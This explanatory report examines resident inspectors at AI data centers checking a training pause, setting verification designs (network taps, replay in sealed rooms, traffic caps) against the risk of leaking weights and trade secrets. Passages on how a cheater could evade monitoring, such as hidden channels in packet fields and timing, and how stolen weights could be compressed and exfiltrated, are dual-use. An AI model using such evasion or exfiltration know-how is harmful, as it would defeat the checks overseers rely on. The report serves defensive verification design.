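# Resident Inspectors at AI Data Centers and the Security of Trade Secrets and Model Weights

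## Resident inspectors and the secrets an AI data center holds

A resident inspector works at a site continuously, or for long periods, to check that its operator keeps a rule or an agreement. An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips on which developers build and run AI models. Resident inspectors there could check, in particular, whether a developer or a state is keeping a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or scaling AI models. Their work would also put them within reach of the industry's most valuable secrets.

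A developer may prefer that everyone pause rather than race, and still do best by secretly continuing while the others stop. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check agreements on AI, treats this as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation lasts only among parties who can detect cheating and expect to deal with each other again. Verification catches and deters violations, and it also lets a developer that has stopped show its rivals that it has. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would threaten them much. If states come to see advanced AI as a source of military power, a pause looks more like the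 chemical case.

Outsiders can learn some things about a data center without permission. Satellite images show the building and its power lines, and intelligence work can test whether a state has declared all its sites. According to Harack and colleagues, such methods reveal the broad outline of a country's investment but give no reliable, continuing knowledge of the computations inside. Company reports do cover those computations, but they come from the party under suspicion. Occasional visits can miss a training run, because an operator can halt it before the inspectors arrive and resume it from the last saved copy after they leave.

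A resident inspector closes that time gap. Someone who is there every day can notice a delivery of chips, new cabling, or a newly locked room, and ask about it the same afternoon. The resident can also watch over measuring equipment. The technical schemes that Harack and colleagues favor rely on hardware that both sides inspect and then monitor continuously, since the operator could otherwise bypass it. But nobody can tell what is being computed by looking at a cabinet. Harack and colleagues consider human checks quick to set up and useful alongside technical methods, but too insecure, and potentially too unreliable, to support an agreement alone. They also assume that developers can spread one training run over several data centers, so an inspector at a single site would see only part of it.

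### Inside a data hall

A simple AI data center is one large room with rows of steel cabinets called racks. Each rack holds servers, and each server holds several AI chips. Dense bundles of cable connect the chips to one another, while a much thinner connection leads out of the building. Storage machines stand at one end. Operators use a separate management network to start, update and monitor the machines.

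During training, the process that builds a model, thousands of these chips work as a single machine for weeks or months. They constantly exchange partial results, so most of the traffic stays inside the room. The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model from which training can resume after a fault. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. In the simplest case, the room then works like many smaller machines, each with its own copy of the model, and requests arrive and answers leave through the outside connection.

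Both activities produce telemetry and logs. Telemetry consists of machine measurements, such as power draw, temperature, chip utilization, and traffic volume. Logs are records that software writes as it works, such as which program started on which chips, when, and under whose account. An inspector can learn far more from logs than from telemetry, but so can anyone else who obtains a copy.

### What there is to steal

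Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable secret an AI data center holds. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the starting point for most later work on the subject, estimated that frontier models took up terabytes of storage and would grow. That is more than an ordinary laptop holds. The weights are kept on storage machines and in the memory of the chips that run them, and every checkpoint is another copy. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), a think tank's review of existing security standards, identifies checkpoints as a weak spot because they are portable copies of the model as well as a means of recovery. Copies have also been kept outside the data center. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, co-lead of a task force on protecting American AI laboratories, said that researchers' laptops sometimes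 still held weights, though she expected the practice to fade.

Hardly anyone needs to read the file of model weights itself, because staff and customers use the model through software that returns answers. For this reason, RAND regards weights as easier to protect than most of what surrounds them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on in conversation. A thief who does get the weights out, however, has a working product. Running the model takes chips and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Foreign states and rival developers have obvious reasons to want the weights, and so do criminals, since anyone who holds them can remove the safety training.

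Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models, such as architectures, training recipes and data mixes. Unlike model weights, some fit into a few lines of code or a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion to the study on weights, describes them as spread across source code, internal documents, chat messages, slideshows and researchers' heads. Many people need them for their work, including engineers, IT staff and the scientists who discovered them. Even a very valuable secret can be easy to leak. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture of modern language models, was so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

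Such methods matter because they reduce the hardware a developer needs. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method can improve every later model the thief builds, whereas stolen weights yield one model. But a thief without the chips, data and engineers to use the method needs a buyer who has them, so the likely buyers are rival developers and states with their own AI programs. Someone who obtains the weights can also work out some of the methods that produced them.

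Training data is bulky too; RAND repeated a rumor that GPT-4's exceeded ten terabytes. It sits on the storage machines that feed a training run, and the teams that collect and clean it see it routinely. Much of it comes from the public internet or commercial sellers, so the developer often doesn't have exclusive access to the raw material. Competitors don't know which sources the developer kept, in what proportions, or what it paid people to write. A list of these choices is short, and in practice belongs with the algorithmic secrets.

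Customer data lies mainly on the inference side, in the memory of the machines that answer requests and in whatever logs the company keeps. The total volume is enormous. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes 133 million conversations from contractors alone. Few employees would normally have reason to read customers' exchanges, but foreign intelligence services would, particularly once armies and spy agencies put their own secrets into AI systems, as Harack and colleagues assume they will. A site that only does training should hold little customer data, so inspectors there would pose less risk to customers.

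The data center's secrets also include the design of the cluster, meaning how its chips, network, power and cooling fit together. The drawings and configuration files are small compared with the weights. Technicians, network engineers and equipment suppliers work with parts of them every day, and an inspector walking the aisles would see some of the layout. A competitor could save money by copying the design, while a saboteur would care more about the management network. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an intruder there can spread from one machine across the cluster. Thiergart cites a theft in a related field, in which an engineer left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

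The last category is security arrangements, such as guard rotas, camera positions, alarm thresholds, and the list of weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. These may fill only a few documents and are worth little in themselves, but they make every other theft easier. Developers treat them as secret. Anthropic redacts parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company's public list of safety goals, partly to avoid telling attackers about current protections. All full-time employees, the board, and the trust that helps oversee the company can read the full version, so many people already have access. A resident inspector would learn much about a site's security arrangements by working there for a year, even without opening a document.

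### Whose inspector?

The risk an inspector poses depends partly on who employs them. The host worries least about an official of the developer's own government, who answers to the same laws as the company and whom the state can vet before granting access. But a government that sees its AI industry as a national asset has a motive to overlook violations, and its military or intelligence agencies may want what the data center holds. RAND built its threat analysis mostly around a foreign state working in secret, and cautioned that developers will find protection much harder where the home state's intelligence services target domestic companies. The inspector's employer also affects who trusts the findings. A report from an American official that an American company has stopped training may satisfy Congress, but the Chinese government has little reason to rely on it.

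Rivals are more likely to trust the findings of an inspector from a rival state or an international body, but the host has the most to fear from such an inspector. A national inspector owes loyalty to a government that may be running its own AI program. An international civil servant formally owes loyalty to the institution, but still has a nationality, perhaps a family at home, and a career to resume there. The home government can use all of these to put pressure on the inspector. It can also nominate someone who is already an intelligence officer.

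Private auditors face commercial pressure instead. If the developer pays the firm, the firm may lose its client by reporting cheating. If the firm also works for competitors, its auditors can carry knowledge from one assignment to the next without any spying, and an individual auditor may later take a job with a rival laboratory. Auditors are also exposed to ordinary espionage. Both RAND studies list bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates among the ways to reach a developer's secrets, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add seduction and leaks by former employees. These methods work on inspectors as well as engineers. The same researchers count an insider who passes on secrets as a thief even if that person was authorized to see them, and inspectors should be held to the same standard.

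### How well developers guard these secrets now

RAND sorted defenses into five security levels according to the attackers they should stop. The figures below are for the people, time and money an attacker puts into a single operation.

| Level | Attackers the defenses should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
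| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state groups on routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states pursuing a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND expects defenses at the first four levels to "likely" succeed against their attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that this claim be plausible. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, so a site at SL2 has no systematic defense against a dishonest inspector.

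Frontier developers seem to be at roughly SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on how companies protect models they use internally, put them at broadly SL3 and credited Anthropic with at least one SL4 measure. Both are outside judgments, and companies do not publish enough for anyone to check them. Anthropic also uses its own scale. The "level 3" in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) refers to the company's rules for guarding weights and preventing misuse, not to RAND's SL3. According to the commentator Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry as a whole.

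A 2026 security failure is relevant to inspectors because it involved outsiders with legitimate but limited access. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's systems, then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic did not notice the problem itself, and the access stayed open for several weeks until an outside tip in April. The company then contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took weights or reached customer data.

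The higher security levels are still being developed. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first version of a standard for the top level. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that developers could build SL5 sites for inference today with proven technology, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Restricted access is awkward for an inspectorate. Even at SL4, RAND would ban devices near the machines that store weights, including an inspector's measuring instruments. Protection of algorithmic secrets probably lags behind that of weights in any case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top levels for such secrets to require cleared staff, travel restrictions and possibly living quarters on site.

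### Seeing too little and seeing too much

Harack and colleagues call the underlying problem the transparency-security tradeoff, and a pause makes it acute. An inspector who may only read the electricity meter at the gate can confirm that the hall is busy, but not whether the company is serving customers, which the pause might allow, or training a new model, which it forbids. An inspector who can also read the program code, logs and checkpoints can answer that question much more easily, but has then seen the training recipe and would need only a copying device to take the weights. Many partial arrangements lie between these extremes, and the methods for confirming a pause differ mainly in how much they expose to reach a given level of certainty.

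A developer can exploit the tension by citing security to keep inspectors out of a room where it has something to hide. An inspector standing outside can't tell this from an honest refusal. But giving inspectors too much access can harm the pause as well as the company, if secrets leak. Leaked weights give a finished model to parties who never promised to stop. Leaked methods reduce the number of chips that a forbidden training run requires, and a smaller run is easier to hide in a building with no resident inspector.

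## Design studies: what an inspector must see to confirm that training has stopped

Several research groups have tried to work out the least an inspector would need to see to confirm that an AI data center has stopped training. They reason from known properties of chips and networks, and from assumptions about how hard the operator will try to cheat. Their studies can show that a check is possible if those assumptions hold, but not that it works in practice, because none of the groups had a commercial data center under inspection to learn from.

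How much the inspector needs to see depends on what the operator claims. An operator that says its chips are off has less to prove than one that says they are busy with permitted work. The literature calls the operator the "prover", since it must show that it complies, and the party checking compliance the "verifier". The prover generally has to reveal more if its claim lets it keep more of its business running.

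### Chips that are switched off

The claim that training has stopped is the easiest to check. Inspectors count the chips, compare serial numbers with the prover's declaration, seal the racks, and install cameras so that nobody can remove or reconnect anything unseen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), judged that states could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had physical access. MIRI is a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

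A power meter then shows whether the chips stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, equates a 10-megawatt site with about 10,000 high-end chips, or one kilowatt per chip. A thousand chips running in secret would therefore add about a megawatt to a reading that should be close to zero. But the meter can't show whether the boards in the racks still work, so a prover could fill the racks with broken boards and run the good ones elsewhere. To check for this, inspectors would want to switch on a random few of the boards in the racks before sealing them.

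The prover reveals the number and type of its chips and some of the building's layout. Weights and code can stay encrypted on the storage machines or be moved off site. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a monitored shutdown as the fallback wherever other checks leave doubt. A shutdown is dependable because an operator can cut the power to a whole site at a single point, but it also stops the site from earning revenue. Their analysis leaves out commercial and legal objections, which a developer with paying customers would raise.

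### Chips without the links for large-scale training

A less drastic arrangement lets the chips run, but without the connections that a large training run needs. During training, each copy of the model uses its share of the data to compute corrections to the weights, called gradients. The copies must combine their gradients after every step, but copies that only answer customers can work separately.

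In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) compared the data traffic needed to train DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, with the traffic needed to answer requests. At two bytes each, the gradients total about 1.3 terabytes, which every copy of the model must send and receive at each training step. If a step takes ten seconds, each copy moves roughly 260 gigabytes per second. A 72-chip machine answering text requests needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, less than a hundred-thousandth as much.

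A verifier can exploit this gap by capping traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggested, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and only enough outside bandwidth for text. This requires minor changes to existing equipment and ongoing checks for extra cables, but nobody has to read any code. The data can stay encrypted, though the verifier sees how much enters and leaves each group, which may hint at the model's size and how busy the service is.

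How much the cap slows covert training depends on where the parties set it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend about one megabyte per second. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 company design brief, allows 125 megabytes per second for a rack of 72 chips to leave room for images, but this also helps a cheater. Suppose the prover trains a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 with a low-communication method, in which each rack works alone for 500 ten-second steps and then exchanges one full set of corrections. The 500 steps take 83 minutes. Under Lucid's cap, the exchange takes about three hours, so the run takes only about three times as long as it would without a cap, assuming the method still works across that many racks. Under the one-megabyte cap, the exchange takes over 15 days, and the run takes more than 250 times as long. Compressing the corrections would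 shorten the exchange under either cap.

Lucid addresses a different violation, a secret run to train a model ten times larger than today's largest. Such a run needs about 480 terabytes of fast memory, or 36 racks' worth, so no single rack can hold a copy of the model. Lucid would also send each incoming request to a random rack, which would make it hard for racks to pass intermediate results to a chosen partner. The company estimates that cheating would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. It produced that figure with an AI research tool, using assumptions chosen to favor the cheater, and had not yet built the system when it published the brief. It concedes that the protection is weaker against smaller models and entirely new training methods. That weakness may be acceptable if the pause forbids only models larger than today's, but not if it forbids all training.

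No cap stops training that fits inside one group of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn about reinforcement learning, because much of that work is inference. The model spends most of the run generating answers and learns from how well they score. Their monitoring software ran on the prover's machines, where the prover could easily falsify the readings. Rival states would need separate measuring hardware and people to guard it.

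### Inference only, with approved models only

An operator that wants to keep its fast internal links has to show what the chips are doing. Training and inference tend to leave different patterns in power draw and chip utilization, but Scher and Thiergart thought it would be hard to tell them apart from this telemetry if a state were disguising one as the other. Temporary access to the code would help, because the verifier could then record what each permitted job looks like. Job logs can't settle whether the chips are training, because the party being inspected writes them.

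Compute accounting makes better use of such records. The prover keeps a register of every job and the chips it used. The verifier checks a sample of the entries, estimates how much work the whole site could have done, and subtracts the declared work. If too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run, the verifier can accept the claim that training has stopped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposed estimating the total with power meters and similar sensors. The prover can still overstate how long a real job took and use the extra chip time for something else, so the verifier needs to know how efficiently each job could have run.

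The chips themselves could also supply the evidence. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne described two existing technologies for this. Attestation lets a chip prove cryptographically that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. Confidential computing sets up a protected area inside the chip, often called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and can prove which code runs there. In principle, the verifier could learn that an approved model is running without receiving it. But the verifier then has to trust the chip, and MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* identifies auditing the hardware as the biggest problem.

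Showing that a site runs only approved models is harder than showing that it runs only inference, because two models of similar size can produce much the same traffic and power readings. The verifier can hold a commitment to each approved model (a short code computed from its weights), but this doesn't show which weights are in the chips' memory at any moment. The verifier also needs evidence that ties individual answers to the committed weights, which the 2026 designs get by recording traffic and replaying a sample of it.

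### Taps, commitments and random samples

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from 2026, describes such a scheme for two states that distrust each other's hardware completely. It works as follows:

1. The parties draw a boundary around a set of servers. Every cable that crosses it passes through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic. Inspectors make sure that no other link exists.
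2. The tap cuts the traffic into slices and computes a hash of each one, a short code that changes if even one bit of the slice changes. The hash serves as the commitment.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fiber. A glass splitter divides the light, so both sides receive the same signal. The prover computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the verifier's tap has sent nothing else.
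4. The prover stores the traffic, along with a list of what each slice contains.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover must bring the matching traffic into a sealed room on its own site, with whatever the room needs to repeat the computation, including the model weights.
6. Computers in the room check that the traffic matches the hashes. They then run the computation again and check that the model is on the approved list.
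7. Each party has its own computers in the room. If their results agree, a short verdict leaves through another split fiber. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation starts.

The verifier outside the building receives only hashes and verdicts, while prompts, answers and weights stay on the site. This works because the prover commits to all the slices before learning which ones the verifier wants, and can't change them afterward.

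The verifier doesn't have to check more records at a larger site. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching a prover that falsifies 1 percent of its records. For the same chance of catching one that falsifies 0.1 percent, it needs about 3,000 checks. Even 0.1 percent of the records could hide a great deal of computing if a single record can cover a huge computation, so the parties also have to limit how much each record can cover.

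All this assumes that the consequences of being caught once are serious enough to deter the prover. Cankaya notes that a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software can also cause a mismatch. A cheater has less to fear if it can blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. The parties would have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, and Cankaya leaves that procedure to others.

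Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed the tap in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). They worry mainly about hidden messages. A prover could encode data in little-used fields of the packets that carry internet traffic, or in tiny delays between packets. The proposed device overwrites those fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate, and evens out the timing. The verifier's side faces similar restrictions. For example, the tap doesn't send the time when it saw a slice, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry stolen information.

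These taps sit on the links between the data center and the outside world, where traffic is relatively light. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts their upfront cost below 0.01 percent of the data center's. Taps in that position make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out, but they do not directly prevent the run. A model trained behind the taps during a pause would be trapped there. If the prover used it to answer customers, the answers would not match a replay with the approved model. But the prover could take the model out once the inspectors left. Cankaya suggests wiping memory by filling it with random data and then checking that the data is all there. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of one group of servers, and hours for its storage drives.

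MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) emphasizes that taps help only if they intercept all or almost all communication. Radio signals, sound and power lines can carry data past a tap. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to reduce such hidden traffic to below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate it.

The scheme also creates a new target for thieves. The prover has to keep its customers' prompts and answers, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as the agreement requires. A company that would otherwise delete this material would have to guard a growing archive of it.

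### Whose machine does the replay?

Someone has to supply the computer that reads the weights in the sealed room. If the verifier trusts that computer, for instance because its own engineers built it, the verifier can be sure which program ran. The verifier can then examine the code to tell training from inference, confirm which model produced an answer, and look for forbidden uses. But the verifier's computer would also hold the prover's code, weights and customer data, and even a very slow leak would matter. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a page of text describing a new training method would take about 20 seconds.

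For this reason, Cankaya calls for much stricter isolation for the sealed room than for the rest of the site. The room would hold at least three sets of computers from different supply chains, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier, and one by a third party. It could be as small as three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data center. Some information could still leak, because a malicious machine can block the verdict by deliberately giving a wrong result, and each such fault can pass one bit to the verifier. The parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

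Neither side can fully trust fast AI chips, even its own, because they are too complicated. Cankaya's design therefore uses a small, simple device to send each job to a fast but untrusted machine without giving it the prover's claimed answer, which a compromised machine would need to fake a match.

When the replay runs on hardware that only the prover trusts, the secrets stay with their owner. The verifier compares commitments to the job's inputs and outputs. It can confirm that the same input gives the same output, and it can limit how much data and computing each job uses. But it can't read the program, so it has a much weaker basis for deciding whether the job was training.

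*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, attempts to rule out training without revealing confidential information. Its method relies on the fact that inference naturally breaks up into small, separate pieces. An answer depends on a fixed model, a prompt and a modest amount of computing, whereas a checkpoint late in a training run depends on all the data and computing that came before it. A site that can reproduce its outputs piece by piece, within tight limits on each piece, should therefore be unable to carry out a frontier training run at the same time. The researchers argue that this holds even for training algorithms designed to beat the test. A small training run might still fit within the limits.

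Zero-knowledge proofs would in principle remove the need to choose between the two kinds of replay. The prover shows that a known computation, applied to a public input and some secret data, gives a particular output. The verifier learns nothing else about the secret data, which here would include the weights. It could be as certain of the result as if it had run the replay itself, without the secrets ever being on its machines.

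The main obstacle is computing time. Cankaya cites a system that needed more than 13 minutes on one AI chip to prove a single pass of a fairly small model over 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. Random sampling eases this, because a few hundred to a few thousand proofs per audit period give a useful guarantee. But the standard systems hide only the weights and make public the model's architecture, which may itself be an algorithmic secret. A proof also covers only the traffic that passes through the taps, so people would still have to watch the cables.

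Replay may also fail to reproduce an output exactly, because chips round numbers as they calculate and the result depends on the order in which they add them up. A different chip, or a different number of customers' requests in the same batch, can slightly change the output. Cankaya argues that the prover can get around this by recording a few details, such as the chip type, the software versions and the batch size. *OVIG* (2026), which presents a method for auditing training, is less optimistic about exact replay in systems optimized for speed and tolerates small differences instead. But a larger tolerance gives a cheater more room to hide something in the differences.

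### A training run that the pause allows

A conditional pause might permit some training, for instance of small models. The prover would then declare the planned model size, data and amount of computing, and would have to show that it kept to the plan. Proving this would reveal more than proving any other claim, because the evidence consists of checkpoints, training data and the code that connects them.

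Verifiers can rely on samples here too. The prover commits to a series of checkpoints and to the batches of data it used between them. The verifier picks an interval, repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint, and compares the result with the later one. Proof-of-Learning, an early method of this kind, concentrates on the intervals where the weights changed most. *ReplayAudit* (2026) instead sorts the training steps by their telemetry and draws random samples from each group. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the trainer keeps a record that a verifier can check with much less work than repeating the run, although the work still grows in proportion to the run's length. If people rather than sealed machines did the checking, they would see most of what a competitor would want to know.

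*ReplayAudit* and *OVIG* address the case of a customer who pays a company to train a model and suspects it of skipping some of the work. In a pause, the verifier worries instead that the company did extra work without declaring it. Even a perfect record of the declared run can't rule that out, so the verifier would still need taps or compute accounting to show that the chips did nothing else.

### A site that says it only serves one model

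Suppose a company has 7,200 chips in 100 racks and says that it serves one existing model and trains nothing. Before the checks begin, inspectors count the chips, trace the cables, disconnect the fast links between racks, and install the taps and traffic caps. The company then loads its model, which exceeds the cap because the weights are far larger than ordinary traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which confirms that the model is allowed. The same server could compute the commitment for later replays. Because the verifier's hardware would briefly hold the complete weights, the company should insist that the server be guarded as strictly as the sealed room.

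From then on, the taps send out hashes continuously. If the verifier picks 300 a day to check, it will have checked 3,000 after ten days, enough for a 95 percent chance of catching cheating in 0.1 percent of the records. The resident inspectors check the seals, record deliveries, watch who works on which machine, and respond when a sensor detects suspicious radio signals, all without needing to open a file.

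The company could still train a small model inside one rack, but would struggle to get it past the taps. It could also openly use the approved model to write training data for a developer elsewhere, and every answer would pass the replay. The agreement would have to specify whether this counts as serving customers or as helping to train a new model, and the computers in the sealed room would have to check the content of the samples for it.

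Finding no training at one site also does not show that training has stopped at any other. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Inspectors at declared sites will not find the other 4.5 million.

The table sorts what the human inspectors at this site need to see from what they can leave to machines.

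| Item | For the inspector to see | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and serial numbers | Necessary | Missing or undeclared chips undermine every other check |
| Cables, taps, cameras and seals | Necessary | A single extra cable can bypass the taps |
| Deliveries, repairs and visitors | Necessary | Most tampering requires physical access |
| Traffic volume of each rack | Necessary | It shows whether the cap holds |
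| Hashes of the traffic | Necessary | They fix the record before the verifier picks samples |
| Power readings | Useful | They can reveal undeclared activity, but hardly its purpose |
| Chip utilization and temperature | Useful | They help with compute accounting, but a prover can disguise them |
| Job logs | Useful | They help the verifier choose samples, but need confirmation by replay |
| Prompts and answers | Unnecessary | The sealed room reads the samples |
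| Model weights | Unnecessary | The sealed room runs them, and the inspector needs only the commitment |
| Inference code and settings | Unnecessary | The sealed room uses them for the replay |
| Training data, recipes and old checkpoints | Unnecessary | Serving a finished model doesn't require them |
| List of unfixed security weaknesses | Unnecessary | It doesn't show what the chips computed |

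Inspectors don't need to see the weights or the code. Whether the verification system as a whole needs access to them depends on the claim being checked. Hardware checks and simple readings are enough to confirm that chips are off, or that they lack the links for a large training run. Confirming that chips with normal links run only inference probably takes more than telemetry, logs and hardware checks, at least against a hostile state, because the readings are ambiguous and the inspected party writes the logs. Cankaya reached a similar conclusion about coarse totals, such as the share of computing that goes into training.

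Verifying that a site runs only approved models requires some machine to run the actual weights and code, unless there are practical zero-knowledge proofs or chips that both sides trust. A developer who says that inspectors don't need its weights and a verifier who says that the check can't work without them may therefore be describing the same arrangement, in which a machine in a sealed room runs the weights without revealing them to inspectors. A domestic regulator may be able to settle for telemetry and logs, because it can punish a company for false statements and question its staff.

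### From the 2025 reports to the 2026 designs

Most of the 2026 work builds on three long reports. Scher and Thiergart's report is dated November 2024 but reached a wider audience in 2025, when the other two came out. All three agree that the technology was not ready, and they differ more on what states should do in the meantime.

Harack and colleagues, at Oxford, judged that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computations immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. They would need special verification hardware in the data centers and a separate data center, examined by both sides, that could run confidential checks. The estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms improve rapidly and that treaties cover even secret military uses of AI.

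Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and proposed six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. States could set up the human layers soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal and well-briefed workforce. A state could probably still get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Baker and colleagues looked only at the use of thousands of chips over several months, so their conclusions don't apply to a pause that also forbids small training runs.

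Scher and Thiergart likewise expected most methods to need years of development. But they stressed that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, which gives human inspectors a larger role. That view seems common among people who draft proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors, while only three include rerunning declared work.

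The 2026 designs are more specific and take two approaches. Lucid Computing, like Sarbakysh and Moskvin, aims only to make large training runs impractical, and does not inspect the content of computations. Sarbakysh and Moskvin have a working prototype, but it has only four chips in two machines. Cankaya still aims to check individual computations, but without the shared computers that both sides had to trust in the designs by Harack and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. Instead, each side brings its own machines, and both must trust only simple parts such as glass splitters.

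Cankaya has good reasons for avoiding shared electronics. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple chips. Other researchers have shown that an attacker can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits.

Cankaya wants states to be able to install the system within weeks or months, for less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors. These are design requirements, so they don't refute the Oxford estimate of five years. The paper leaves open how to install the taps securely, power them, and raise an alarm that a hostile state can't suppress. The design is also further along for inference than for training. To monitor training, the verifier would need either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on internal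 links that carry far more traffic.

Scher (2026), who co-wrote the earlier MIRI report, argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt has to address algorithms and data as well as computing power, so that progress in one doesn't cancel out limits on another. Inspecting chips can't rule out such progress, because researchers can develop better methods in small experiments, or at a whiteboard, while the data center passes every check.

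The newer designs would also change the inspector's job. Cankaya wants machines to replace manual inspection wherever possible, partly for confidentiality and partly because the system would have to screen millions of computations a day. People would still guard the cables, the doors and the sealed room, where a disloyal inspector could do the most damage. Cankaya counts compromised inspectors and guards among the few ways a verifier could get secrets out of the building, and suggests that the prover insist on teams from different backgrounds whose members watch one another.

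## Threat analyses: what a person on site could carry away

An inspector who steals a secret has to get it out of the building, and how hard that is depends mostly on the secret's size. Model weights fill a storage drive, while many algorithmic secrets fit on a page, so a defense that protects one may do almost nothing for the other.

In a threat analysis, security researchers list the ways a thief could reach a secret, then ask experts how feasible each one is and what would block it. These studies are good at finding gaps in a defense, but they can't show how often thieves use those gaps, because successful thieves keep quiet and their victims may never notice the theft.

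### Moving a terabyte

A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter. Leaking it through a hidden channel would take about 250 years at 1 kilobit per second, or about 12 days at 1 megabyte per second. A 2,000-character note on a training method, roughly 350 words, is 500 million times smaller than the model.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 kilobit per second | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
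|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 250 years | 12 days |
| The same weights, compressed 16 times | 62.5 gigabytes | 16 years | 17 hours |
| The same weights, compressed 100 times | 10 gigabytes | 2.5 years | Under 3 hours |
| Training code, 50,000 lines of 40 characters | 2 megabytes | 4.4 hours | 2 seconds |
| A 2,000-character note | 2 kilobytes | 16 seconds | Almost no time |

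The compressed sizes are based on *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). Developers can shrink a model by a factor of about four and still run it efficiently with little loss of quality. A thief can compress it further because they can accept slow unpacking and repair some of the damage with a little extra training. Under these conditions, the researchers compressed weights by a factor of 16 with little loss of ability, and they think a factor of 100 may be feasible.

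Even then, getting the weights out through the hidden channel takes two and a half years. A model that old would normally have lost most of its value. During a pause, though, nobody is supposed to train a better one, so weights leaked over several years could still be close to the best available when the transfer finishes.

The traffic caps that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed to prevent large training runs would also slow a theft, but less than the limit on each rack suggests. If each of 100 racks may send 1 megabyte per second, a thief who could use the whole site's allowance would need less than three hours to send the full terabyte. To protect the weights, the host also has to limit the site's total outgoing traffic and check what it contains. Replaying random samples would help, because weights disguised as answers to customers would not match the approved model's output. But the replay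 happens later, so it may reveal a theft without preventing it.

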